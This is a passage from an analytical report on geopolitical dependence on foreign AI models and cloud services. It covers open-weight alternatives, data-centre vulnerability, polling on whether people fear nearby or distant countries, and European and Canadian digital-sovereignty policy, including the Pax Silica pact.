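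In the table, users can replace an AI model in one day, while cloud storage and software take 200 days to move. In both cases the substitute is 90 per cent as good as the original. The figures are invented, except for the 18 days, which is about how long Fable was unavailable.

| Length of the cut-off | Loss: AI model | Loss: cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 2.7 days' worth of service | 18 days' worth |
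| One year | 37 days' worth | 217 days' worth |

Dependence on a cloud provider is usually more dangerous than dependence on one AI model, because switching providers is harder. Changing models may mean little more than sending requests to another company. But moving a tax authority's records means copying huge files, rewriting software and retraining staff, and it is much harder if the old provider has already cut off access.

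The calculation treats every day as equally harmful, which is wrong for some users. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals were among those that had lost Fable. A hospital that relied on a model for urgent work could suffer serious harm in the first hour, while an office that used it to draft letters could wait. Replacing a model will also take more work as companies hand longer tasks to AI, because they will have built and tested more software around it.

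A cut-off also harms the state that orders it. Its companies lose sales, and other customers may leave before they are cut off too. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that using this control could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

A state loses some of its leverage each time it cuts off cloud services or AI models, because some foreign customers switch to other suppliers. If a fifth of the remaining customers leave for good after each cut-off, only about half (0.8³) are left after three. A state that threatens its neighbour with an army doesn't lose leverage this way, because the neighbour can't move.

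These costs may restrain a government less than Macron hoped, since companies and their investors pay most of them. Anthropic was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public when the order arrived. But the administration had already banned federal agencies from using its models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", so officials may not have been very troubled by the company's losses.

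### Replacing a closed model with an open one

Open-weight models limit the damage from losing access to a closed model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A country that lost access to American AI could therefore switch to a model about as capable as the best ones available to the public in early September. In October, Epoch AI found that the gap in hacking skills was about twice as long, so a country that needed AI to defend its networks would lose more.

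Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its maker can't take them back. Khawam (2026) makes this point about controlling dangerous models in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The same fact makes open-weight models attractive to customers who fear a cut-off. If China and France quarrelled, a French ministry running the Chinese model Kimi on its own computers could keep using it.

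It might not get the next version, however. CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted in October 2026 that Beijing had announced draft export controls, a possible sign that it was becoming less willing to share its models. A country with a model three months behind the best would be fifteen months behind after a year without updates. That loss would be slow compared with what happened on 12 June, and would leave the country time to find another supplier.

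CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Users still need updates, technical support and software to connect the models to other systems. Lawfare compares free Chinese models to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies built telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its supplier, and did so by bringing in another Chinese company.

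For some countries, the change would also bring the supplier closer. An Indian ministry that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would escape Washington's control but rely on a neighbour that India has fought and still has a border dispute with. Using downloaded weights is less risky than renting a Chinese service, but India might still worry about hidden flaws in the model.

Open weights don't remove the need for computers either. The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. Chips that a country has already installed will usually keep running after an export ban, so withholding new ones does harm gradually. A ministry that rents its chips from an American cloud company could lose them as quickly as it lost Fable, even if the model is free.

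### Where the computers are

Cloud services run in data centres, which a nearby enemy can bomb. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

Amazon said the two AWS facilities in the UAE were "directly struck", while a drone landed near the one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply. Kahn (2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that they also affected taxi apps, food delivery and business software.

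Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Iran said it had deliberately targeted Amazon. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected its work.

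The damage was worse because AWS keeps its backups fairly close together. It divides its UAE operation into three zones, each with its own buildings and power, so that customers can keep working if one fails. Suppose each zone has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, for unrelated reasons such as a fire. The chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03 per cent. The calculation is useless in a war, because an enemy that can reach one zone can usually reach the others. Iran knocked out two of the three on the same day.

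Washington, 11,000 km away, could therefore order Amazon to close a UAE customer's account, and Iran could bomb the servers from across the Gulf. Iran had no legal authority over Amazon, so it had to use drones, and it could use them only because the data centres were within range. Its strikes interrupted more essential services than the American order did in June, although an order to stop all cloud services to a country could do much more harm than either.

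Geography also matters because cloud services and AI models depend on physical cables. A ministry can't use a model hosted in Virginia if it can't connect to it. In February 2023, two undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands broke within a week, and about 14,000 residents had very poor internet access for about 50 days. Taiwanese officials blamed Chinese ships but didn't say the damage was deliberate. The islands lie close to the Chinese coast, where a ship can cut a cable by dragging its anchor. Countries with many cables are harder to isolate because traffic can take another route.

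Moving data abroad can protect it from a dangerous neighbour. Days before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that the government could store data outside the country. Ukrainian agencies then copied important records to servers that Amazon and Microsoft ran elsewhere in Europe. This made Ukraine more dependent on companies under US jurisdiction, but the records were safer abroad than in Ukraine, where an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data centre.

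## Do people fear near countries more than distant ones?

When pollsters ask people which country most threatens their own, most name one nearby. The main exception is the United States, which ranks first in several countries on other continents. Answers change a good deal when pollsters ask about danger to the whole world instead.

### Threats to one's own country

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 31,938 adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025. *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (Fetterolf, Clancy and Lippert, 2025) reports the results. Respondents could name any country, or none, instead of choosing from a list.

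Russia was the most common answer in eight of the ten European countries, and in Spain it roughly tied with the United States. The table compares the share naming Russia with the distance from Moscow to each capital.

| Country | Distance from Moscow | Named Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1,150 km | 81% |
| Sweden | 1,230 km | 77% |
| Hungary | 1,570 km | 33% |
| Germany | 1,610 km | 59% |
| Netherlands | 2,150 km | 57% |
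| Greece | 2,230 km | 3% |
| Italy | 2,380 km | 32% |
| France | 2,490 km | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 2,500 km | 49% |
| Spain | 3,440 km | 26% |

Fear of Russia mostly falls with distance. Across the ten countries, the correlation between the rankings by closeness to Moscow and by fear of Russia is about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Ten countries are too few to prove much, and Greece and Hungary clearly don't fit the pattern.

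Of the Greeks surveyed, 74 per cent named Turkey as a threat, a neighbour with which Greece has long-running disputes over the Aegean Sea. Although Greece is an exception to the pattern for Russia, its people still fear a nearby country most.

In Hungary, party loyalty mattered more than distance. Only 11 per cent of people who supported Fidesz, then the governing party, named Russia as a threat, compared with 52 per cent of other Hungarians. The two groups live equally far from Moscow, but the gap between them is wider than the gap between Poland and France. Fidesz supporters were more likely to name Ukraine, which borders Hungary and was at war with Russia. Germans were also split by party, as 31 per cent of supporters of the right-wing AfD named Russia, compared with 67 per cent of other Germans.

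Outside Europe, 40 per cent of South Koreans named North Korea and 41 per cent of Indians named Pakistan. China came second in both countries, with 33 per cent. Fetterolf and colleagues conclude that proximity and historical conflict both seem important. A survey like this can't easily separate the two, since most countries have fought their neighbours more often than anyone else.

People in Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Indonesia named the United States as a threat more often than any other country, and it roughly tied for first in Kenya and Spain. Jakarta is about 16,000 km from Washington, so distance doesn't stop people from fearing a country. But 68 per cent of Mexicans and 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States, compared with 40 per cent of Indonesians, the highest share in any other country surveyed. The average across the 22 surveyed countries that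 don't border the United States was about 18 per cent.

A distant state can also rank as the top threat because people have no strong fear of any nearby country. The United States ranked first in Argentina, but only 24 per cent of Argentines named it, and 21 per cent gave no answer.

Because Pew asked people to name only one country, its figures could miss a large rise in fear of a distant state. Suppose a Pole rates the danger from Russia at 8 out of 10 and the danger from a distant country that leads in AI at 3. If the rating for the distant country rises to 7, the Pole fears it far more than before but still names Russia.

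### Canada from 2019 to 2025

Distances between countries don't change, so a large change in fear must have another cause. The Pew Research Center asked a slightly different but comparable question in 2019. The table shows the share of people in each year who named the United States as the greatest threat to their country.

| Country | 2019 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20% | 59% | +39 |
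| Mexico | 56% | 68% | +12 |
| Brazil | 18% | 29% | +11 |
| Australia | 12% | 20% | +8 |
| South Korea | 13% | 13% | 0 |
| Nigeria | 14% | 13% | −1 |
| Israel | 4% | 1% | −3 |
| Argentina | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| Turkey | 46% | 30% | −16 |

Donald Trump was president in both years, but by 2025 he was saying that Canada should become the fifty-first American state and had announced heavy tariffs on Canadian goods. So perceived aggressive intentions, the last of Walt's four sources of threat, are the most likely explanation for the rise in Canada.

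American AI companies also became much more powerful between 2019 and 2025, but that can't explain why fear of the United States rose so much more in Canada than in South Korea and Australia. People in all three countries were exposed to the same companies, yet South Koreans' and Australians' fear rose little or not at all.

The Canadian figures also suggest that nearness has little effect on fear when a neighbour seems friendly. In 2019 Canadians were about as likely as Brazilians to name the United States as a threat, although Brazil is thousands of kilometres farther away. This fits the idea that nearness adds more to fear when countries' interests conflict more.

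If proximity amplifies the effect of hostility, hostile words from Washington should frighten neighbours most. The share of people naming the United States as a threat rose by an average of about 26 points in Canada and Mexico and fell by about 2 points in the other seven countries. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Trump did not threaten to annex Australia or Nigeria. Events elsewhere also affected the results. In Turkey, the share naming Israel rose from 10 to 43 per cent, leaving fewer people to name the United States.

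Some Canadians saw the United States as a threat and still valued it as an ally. In 2025, 55 per cent named it as Canada's most important ally, and 25 per cent named it as both the top ally and the top threat.

### Fear of tariffs and fear of invasion

Fetterolf and colleagues also report what kind of threat people had in mind. Among Canadians who named the United States, 77 per cent said it posed a great deal of threat to their economy and 53 per cent said the same of their national security. Among South Koreans, the figures were 65 and 33 per cent. Poles who named Russia worried more about security (72 per cent) than the economy (44 per cent).

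Economic fear of the United States varied little with distance among the people who named it. In Mexico, 64 per cent of them saw a great deal of economic threat, almost the same share as in South Korea. Only people who had named the United States answered the question, so the figures don't show how common economic fear is in the whole population. A tariff is no harder to impose on a distant country than on a neighbour. The same is true of cutting off cloud services or AI models, so it may cause a similar kind of fear.

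The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eleven countries in November 2025. Respondents rated 32 risks to their own country, including several foreign states, on how serious each risk was, how soon it might arrive, how much damage it would do, whether it was growing and how prepared their country was. The five answers are combined into a score from 0 to 100. Because people rate each risk separately, they can report fear of several countries at once.

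The perceived risk from the United States rose by 19 points in Canada and 18 in India in a year, according to GZERO Media (2026). Delhi is about 12,000 km from Washington, so distance did little to limit the increase there. In August 2025 the United States had put tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods. The perceived risk was still higher in Canada, at 62, than in India, at 42.

The Munich Security Conference also asked whether people saw various countries as allies or threats, and subtracted the share saying "threat" from the share saying "ally". Russia scored considerably worse than the United States everywhere except China and India. It scored worse even in Canada, where Pew had found that far more people named the United States than Russia as the greatest threat. The many Canadians who still call the United States an ally raise its score here, but they don't affect the share who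 name it as the top threat.

### The biggest threat to the world

A much larger survey, the Democracy Perception Index 2026, seems at first to contradict the finding that people fear nearby countries most. The polling firm Nira Data surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries between 19 March and 21 April for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation in Denmark. Geopolitical Economy Report's *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China* gives the answers of 23,968 people in 84 countries to a question about the biggest threat to the world. The United States came first in 65 countries, Russia in ten and Israel in seven. Iran came first in Israel, and China in Japan.

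The website is strongly hostile to American foreign policy, and a Reuters report in The Daily Asian Age, *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026), seems to put the United States behind Russia and Israel on this question. But Aris (2026) reports in *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China* that Nira Data's chief executive, Nico Jaspers, also referred to the "increasingly widespread perception" of the United States as the world's biggest threat. His remark supports the count of 65. However, the survey averaged only about 285 respondents per country, so a lead of a few points in any one country could be due to chance.

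The larger reason for caution is the wording. Let h(i, j) be the harm that country j might do to country i. Someone in country i who thinks about their own country compares

h(i, j) for each possible j.

Someone who thinks about the world compares

the sum of h(i, j) over every country i.

The respondent's location matters in the first comparison but drops out of the second.

Suppose there are 100 other countries. A regional power could do 8 units of harm to each of its five neighbours and none to anyone else, while a global power could do 2 units to all 100. A person living next to the regional power has four times as much to fear from it as from the global power. But the regional power could do only 40 units of harm in total, while the global power could do 200. That person could sensibly name the regional power as the greatest threat to their own country and the global power as the greatest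 threat to the world, without believing that distance no longer matters.

The survey's timing was also unfavorable to the United States. Nira Data began it less than three weeks after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran, when the dangers of American power were especially prominent in the news.

Where people lived still affected their answers. Nearly all the countries that named Russia were in Europe, and those that named Israel were in the Middle East and North Africa. Perhaps some people think first of their own region even when asked about the world.

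The same index includes a question about fear of a foreign attack, which is closer to Pew's question. *A world more afraid* (Aris, 2026) reports that this fear was highest in Ukraine, Georgia and Lebanon, which have each been attacked or live under threat of attack. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* reports that support for military preparedness was also highest in countries close to an active or recent conflict.

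Finland and Sweden are exceptions. Fear of attack was low in both countries, even though Finland has a land border of more than 1,300 km with Russia. Aris attributes this partly to their membership of NATO. Pew had found that 77 per cent of Swedes considered Russia the greatest threat to their country, so people can agree about which country is most dangerous without being very afraid that it will attack.

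Dislike of a country follows distance less closely than fear of attack does. Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026) reports how favourably people see countries on an index from −100 to +100. Worldwide, the United States scored −16, Russia −11 and China +7. Europeans rated Russia much lower, at −47. But people in Asia and the Pacific viewed China positively on average, while Europeans, who live farther away, gave it −14.

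Respondents also said whether they wanted American military bases in their country. According to Aris, more people wanted them than not in only four of 97 places: Puerto Rico, Poland, Israel and South Korea. Puerto Rico is American territory, but the other three have a hostile state nearby, which fits Walt's idea that a distant great power makes an attractive ally against a closer threat.

### Comparing the two questions

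Between 17 June and 1 July 2026, YouGov asked people in seven countries about the greatest threat to global peace. YouGov (2026) gives the most common answer for six of the countries, and the table compares these answers with the Pew survey of early 2025.

| Country | Greatest threat to own country, Fetterolf and colleagues | Greatest threat to global peace, YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Russia, 81% | Russia, 59% |
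| Germany | Russia, 59% | Russia, 42% |
| United Kingdom | Russia, 49% | Russia, 39% |
| France | Russia, 50% | Russia, 33% |
| Canada | United States, 59% | United States, 37% |
| Australia | China, 52% | United States, 30% |

The leading country's share is lower in every row of the last column, and in Australia the United States replaces China. We would expect this if people think less about their own location when they answer a question about the world. But the surveys took place more than a year apart, and a war started in between, so wording can't explain all of the difference. Poles remained the most likely to name Russia, which again suggests that people still consider where they live to some extent.

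German polls from about the same time are easier to compare. In early 2025, Pew found that 19 per cent of Germans named the United States as the greatest threat to their own country. The Allensbach Institute found that 46 per cent considered it a threat to world peace, according to Protothema's *Two-thirds of Germans consider the US a threat to world peace*. By early 2026 Allensbach's figure had reached 65 per cent, though more Germans still named Russia. Both countries' shares exceed half, so people must have been able to name more than one country, which alone would raise the American share.

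The difference is even larger when pollsters ask about each country in turn. In 2018, Pew found that 67 per cent of South Koreans saw American power and influence as a threat (Seldin, 2019, *U.S. Power, Influence Seen as Greater Threat than Russia, China*). A year later, only 13 per cent named the United States as the greatest threat to South Korea. People rating each country separately can worry about North Korea, China and the United States, but they will usually choose a closer country if they have to pick one.

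This wording also produced high figures for the United States well before the current AI boom. Axios' *The threat from America* (2018) reports that in 2017, 39 per cent of people across 38 countries called US power and influence a major threat, compared with 31 per cent each for Russia and China. So a poll that finds widespread worry about American power today is weak evidence that AI has changed anything.

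### Questions about technology

Few of these surveys connect fear of technology with a particular country. In the Munich index, people in the G7 countries ranked cyberattacks the most serious of the 32 risks. Artificial intelligence, which the index groups with autonomous robots, rose twelve places in the G7 ranking between 2021 and 2025. But neither item specifies an attacker or an AI developer. A Japanese respondent who worries about cyberattacks may be thinking of nearby North Korea, of criminals on another continent or of nobody in particular.

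YouGov found that people in the seven countries it surveyed widely expected China to become the leading technological power within 20 years. But China wasn't the most common answer to the question about threats to peace in any of the six countries in the table. Expecting a country to lead in technology evidently isn't enough to make people fear it most, although people asked about peace are likely to think of countries already at war.

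YouGov did almost all of its fieldwork during the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Canadians and Australians named the United States most often as a threat, but Trump's foreign policy and the war with Iran are more obvious reasons than the suspension. Majorities in every other country YouGov surveyed still wanted good relations with the United States.

### Does it matter how close people live to a cyberattack?

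In September 2020, hackers locked about thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany with ransomware, software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient who needed urgent surgery to Wuppertal, about 30 km away, and the patient died soon afterwards. Gomez and Shandler's *Trust at Risk* (2024) uses this attack to test whether people who live closer to a cyberattack react more strongly.

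Research on terrorism and other political violence usually finds a "ripple effect", in which people near an attack suffer the most. To test whether cyberattacks follow the same pattern, researchers surveyed 707 residents of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Düsseldorf, about three weeks after the hospital was attacked. They used postcodes to calculate how far each person lived from the hospital, which was 57 km on average.

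Gomez and Shandler found the reverse of the usual pattern. Political trust was highest among people close to the hospital and lowest among those far away. They suggest that people farther away, with no direct experience of the attack, relied on abstract ideas about what cyberattacks can do, which were worse than what had happened. In the same survey, people who knew many details of the attack felt less dread than people who knew only that it had taken place, which fits this explanation.

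The study shows that distance from the victim may not reassure people after a cyberattack. It can't show whether distance from the attacker does, because all the respondents were reacting to the same attackers. German officials didn't publicly blame Russian hackers until months later, so most respondents had no reliable way to know where the attack came from.

Trust in politicians also isn't a direct measure of fear. Klymak and Vlandas's *Conflict Abroad and Political Trust at Home* (2025) compares people in eleven European countries who answered the same survey before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Trust in politicians and parliaments rose after the invasion, and the effect depended on how close people were to the conflict. Danger can make people rally behind their leaders, so high trust near Düsseldorf might mean residents were less frightened, or that they were frightened and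 rallied. People who live near a city hospital may also differ from those in distant towns in ways that affect their trust in politicians.

### Varying the attacker's location

An experiment could test the perception claim more directly by varying only where an attack comes from. Most research on public reactions to cyberattacks has had other aims. In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, for example, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti ran survey experiments with about 600 people in each of the United States, Britain and Israel to study whether attacks on critical infrastructure reduce trust in government.

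A better test would invent a hostile country and show it to some people on a map 500 km away and to others 8,000 km away. Each group would then read about a power cut that this country had caused, either with a missile or with malicious code. Let F be the average fear in each group. The effect of distance would be

for missiles: F(near, missile) − F(far, missile)

for code: F(near, code) − F(far, code).

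If the first difference is large and the second is close to zero, digital attacks remove the effect of distance on fear. If both are equally large, people fear neighbours more whatever the weapon. Researchers would have to state that the two countries have no border dispute, because people might otherwise assume that a neighbour has one and fear it for that reason.

Psychologists have found that fear can also make things seem closer. In *See Your Friends Close and Your Enemies Closer* (2012), Xiao and Van Bavel reported that fans of the New York Yankees baseball team judged the stadium of their fiercest rivals to be closer than that of a less threatening team, although the two were about equally far away. People who fear a distant country that leads in AI might similarly come to think of it as closer, so researchers should measure distance on a map instead of asking people how near a country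 feels.

### When publics and governments disagree

Public opinion can be a poor guide to what governments fear. In the Pew Research Center's 2019 survey, 32 per cent of South Koreans named China as the greatest threat, 23 per cent named Japan and only 21 per cent named North Korea. South Korea was then in a bitter dispute with Japan over trade and wartime forced labour. Yet its army was still organised mainly to stop an invasion from the North.

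Ordinary people also know less than officials about digital threats. Intelligence agencies find intrusions they never make public, and few citizens know which foreign company stores their tax records. An official responsible for those records may worry about a distant supplier long before such concern appears in opinion polls. Officials may also play down a threat in public when it comes from an ally whose troops or technology they need.

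## Do governments treat a distant AI leader as they treat a threatening neighbour?

In 2025 and 2026, many governments friendly to the United States spent money to depend less on American computing. None of the distant governments armed or formed an alliance against the United States, and several joined a new American-led bloc. These governments have mostly responded to the danger of a digital cut-off by looking for other suppliers while keeping the same allies.

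### What governments would do if distance no longer mattered

If distance no longer reduces threat, balance-of-threat theory predicts that a state far from an AI leader will respond to it as it would to an equally strong and hostile neighbour. It would build up its own strength, ally with other states that fear the leader, or stop relying on the leader. A weak state might side with the leader instead.

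Of these responses, cutting dependence is the weakest evidence of fear, because it's cheap. Suppose officials think there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost 1 billion euros. Avoiding it is worth up to 20 million euros a year to them, even though they think it very unlikely. Arming or forming an alliance against the United States would cost far more and would invite retaliation, so a government would have to be much more afraid to do either.

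### Money for domestic computing

Governments usually call the aim of these programmes digital sovereignty, meaning that a country can run the computing it needs without permission from a foreign government or company. These are some of the larger European, British and Canadian commitments.

| Government | Measure | Sum | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Domestic AI computing strategy | C$2 billion | April 2024 |
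| EU | Fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres | €20 billion | February 2025 |
| Britain | National supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | June 2025 |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit, to back British AI companies | Up to £500 million | June 2025 |
| EU | Tender for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions | €180 million | October 2025 |
| Canada | Public AI infrastructure | C$926 million over five years | November 2025 |

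The EU's gigafactories are still at an early stage. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Brussels plans up to seven and expects, in early 2027, to choose the consortia that will build them.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a stricter set of laws called the Technological Sovereignty Package. Its most contentious part, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would rate cloud and AI services on four levels of sovereignty and keep the most sensitive public work away from suppliers that a foreign government could order to cut off service. Heiber (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the plan, quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as wanting to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch". The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the act.

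Brussels is worried mainly about the United States. According to the think tank CER, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while European companies' share has halved since 2017, from nearly 30 per cent. The proposal would make governments assess what would happen if, for instance, an American president stopped services to punish Europe. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that American and European experts had long called for this kind of protection against Chinese suppliers, but that Europe was directing it "westward".

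Europe's defence plans, however, suggest that its governments see Russia as a greater threat than the United States. In March 2025 the Commission proposed a plan to raise up to 800 billion euros for defence, 40 times the gigafactory fund, and its accompanying strategy named Russia as the main threat. The ratio doesn't measure relative fear, because both figures include money that the Commission only hopes others will spend, and tanks cost more than software. But most European armed forces depend heavily on American aircraft, missiles and satellites, which their governments would be unlikely to accept if they considered Washington as dangerous as Moscow.

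Much of the new computing will also run on American chips. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, in Jülich, Germany, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Installed chips would keep running under an export ban, so the spending protects Europe better against a sudden cut-off than against a long embargo.

### The EU–Canada Alliance for the Future

Canada and the EU launched the Alliance for the Future in Montréal on 30 October 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) states that sovereignty now requires secure access to AI, energy, vaccines and payment systems, among other things. Canada joined the European undertaking that runs the JUPITER supercomputer, so Canadian researchers and companies can use it. Canada is also due to become the EU's first "Associate Member", though the two sides have yet to decide what that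 means.

The partnership between the EU and Canada had been growing for some time. Their first Digital Partnership Council met in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership* (2025). In *Major partnership between Canada and EU on track for October reveal*, Smith (2026) linked the larger plan to President Trump "ratcheting up tensions".

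Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) looks more like balancing against the United States than anything else America's friends have done, but its terms are mild. The leaders promise more pressure on Russia and confirm Canada's commitment to defending Europe's eastern flank. They "deeply regret" American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. They also plan joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", but they don't promise to help each other against Washington.

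Canada's part in the partnership is also poor evidence that distance has stopped mattering, because Canada is America's neighbour. Long before AI, Walt expected a country that feels threatened by a strong neighbour to look for friends across an ocean. Only the European side involves a distant state's worries about the United States, and the EU had joined an American initiative four months earlier.

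### Why the EU joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres, and make it less dependent on China. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first members, while the EU and Canada began as guests, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

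ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* reports that the EU signed on 23 June 2026. By then, Anthropic's best models had been unavailable to all foreigners for eleven days, on American orders. If European governments had viewed Washington as they view a dangerous neighbour, this would have been an obvious time to refuse, or at least to wait.

France had held the EU back from joining Pax Silica and called the pact a form of colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. Paris and several other capitals worried that membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join so that Europe would present a united front to Washington (Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*). Some governments were already joining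 on their own, which made it harder for Brussels to stay out. Reiners writes that France gave way after informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy American controls on chip equipment, such as machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the European Commission believed a joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and planned to ask Washington to confirm this. The Commission's envoy returned without that guarantee, the one the EU most wanted. Under the related trade deal, the EU is still due to buy at least 40 billion dollars' worth of American AI chips.

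The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. This makes some sense. Europe doesn't make enough advanced chips and would have to buy them from American or East Asian companies whether or not it joined, so membership might give it some influence over the terms. The declaration isn't legally binding, so the EU gave up little by signing, and its signature is only modest evidence of loyalty.

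Washington has since tried to make membership more exclusive. In August, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a leaked State Department letter telling 35 partner countries that they couldn't belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries signed a broader agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. The Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (观察者网, 2026) lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The agreement covers ports, energy and communications as well as chips, but creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions on China.

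American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries had objected to vague definitions and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. These are complaints about the terms of cooperation. A government that thought the United States was as threatening as Russia would have had more basic objections.

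### Is it safe to depend on American AI?

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries pursuing digital sovereignty waste money when each builds its own cloud and its own AI model. He says forty national champions would sell much the same product in markets too small to support one of them, and by the time they had copied last year's technology, American companies would have moved on. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity". He thinks a country should instead specialise in something new, buy the rest from partners it trusts, and keep for itself the knowledge its companies gain from using AI.

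His main example is 5G, the current standard for mobile networks. The United States had no big maker of 5G radio equipment, and rather than create one, it bought from allies and concentrated on software and cloud services.

The economic part of this argument is strong. Few countries could build a model as good as the best American ones, and a poor domestic model may be worse than an open-weight one that is free to download. But the 5G example assumes that the buyer can trust the supplier. Congress provided about 5 billion dollars to help American telephone companies remove equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. In the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, Helberg himself warns that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash", and he also says that American-led systems must become the global default. European officials could apply his warning about dependency to American suppliers too. Reiners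 points out that Helberg doesn't discuss why Europeans want sovereignty.

Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI, argues that countries without leading AI companies can safely rely on American AI if the United States also relies on them. Neither side has much reason to break off the relationship if both would lose a lot. Europe's best asset is ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

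Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warns that the dependence may be one-sided. That could happen even if both sides would eventually lose the same amount, because one would lose it faster. A ministry loses its cloud service within hours, while a chip factory that can't buy new machines keeps using its old ones.

Suppose that in a complete break, Europe loses 1 unit a day from the start, while the United States loses nothing for 300 days and then 2 units a day.

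| Days since the break | Europe's total loss | America's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 600 | 600 | 600 |

The losses are equal after 600 days, but Europe would probably have given in long before that. Europe could hurt the United States sooner by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep ASML's machines running. Washington could respond by withholding the American components that ASML needs to build new machines.

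So Leicht's approach works only if Europe can hold out long enough for its own leverage to take effect. Domestic cloud services and open-weight models would help it do so even if they were worse than American ones, because in a dispute they would only have to keep hospitals and tax offices running. This is a better argument for a modest sovereignty programme than the hope of overtaking American companies, and Helberg's objection to duplication doesn't refute it.

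### Sweden, Japan and Brazil

A government's defence plans show which state it fears might attack it, and its technology policy shows which states' suppliers it distrusts. These can be different states, as a comparison of Sweden, Japan and Brazil shows. Sweden is close to Russia, Japan is close to China, and Brazil is far from both and from the United States.

Sweden's government treats Russia as the main threat in its defence plan for 2025–2030. Sweden joined NATO in 2024 because of that threat, after two centuries outside military alliances, and has given American forces access to 17 of its bases.

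Sweden's best-known technology restriction targeted China. In 2020 its telecoms regulator banned Huawei and ZTE equipment from new 5G networks, although Beijing is about 6,700 km from Stockholm. The EU's proposed cloud law would add protection against American suppliers, an idea Sweden has supported without enthusiasm. In 2022 Sweden was among the governments that objected to sovereignty requirements in an earlier EU plan for certifying cloud services.

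Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, has described technology and defence ties with Washington as parts of the same relationship. *Pax Silica*, an article on an activist website that opposes the pact of that name, reports that she listed NATO membership, a bilateral defence agreement and the Pax Silica pact together while signing a technology deal with the United States. For a country worried about Russia, American protection is a strong reason to accept American computing.

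Japan's National Security Strategy of 2022 calls China the country's greatest strategic challenge, and the government has doubled its target for defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP. Its technology policy is also directed mainly at China. Japan has been trying to diversify its supply of rare earths, metals used in electronics, since China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

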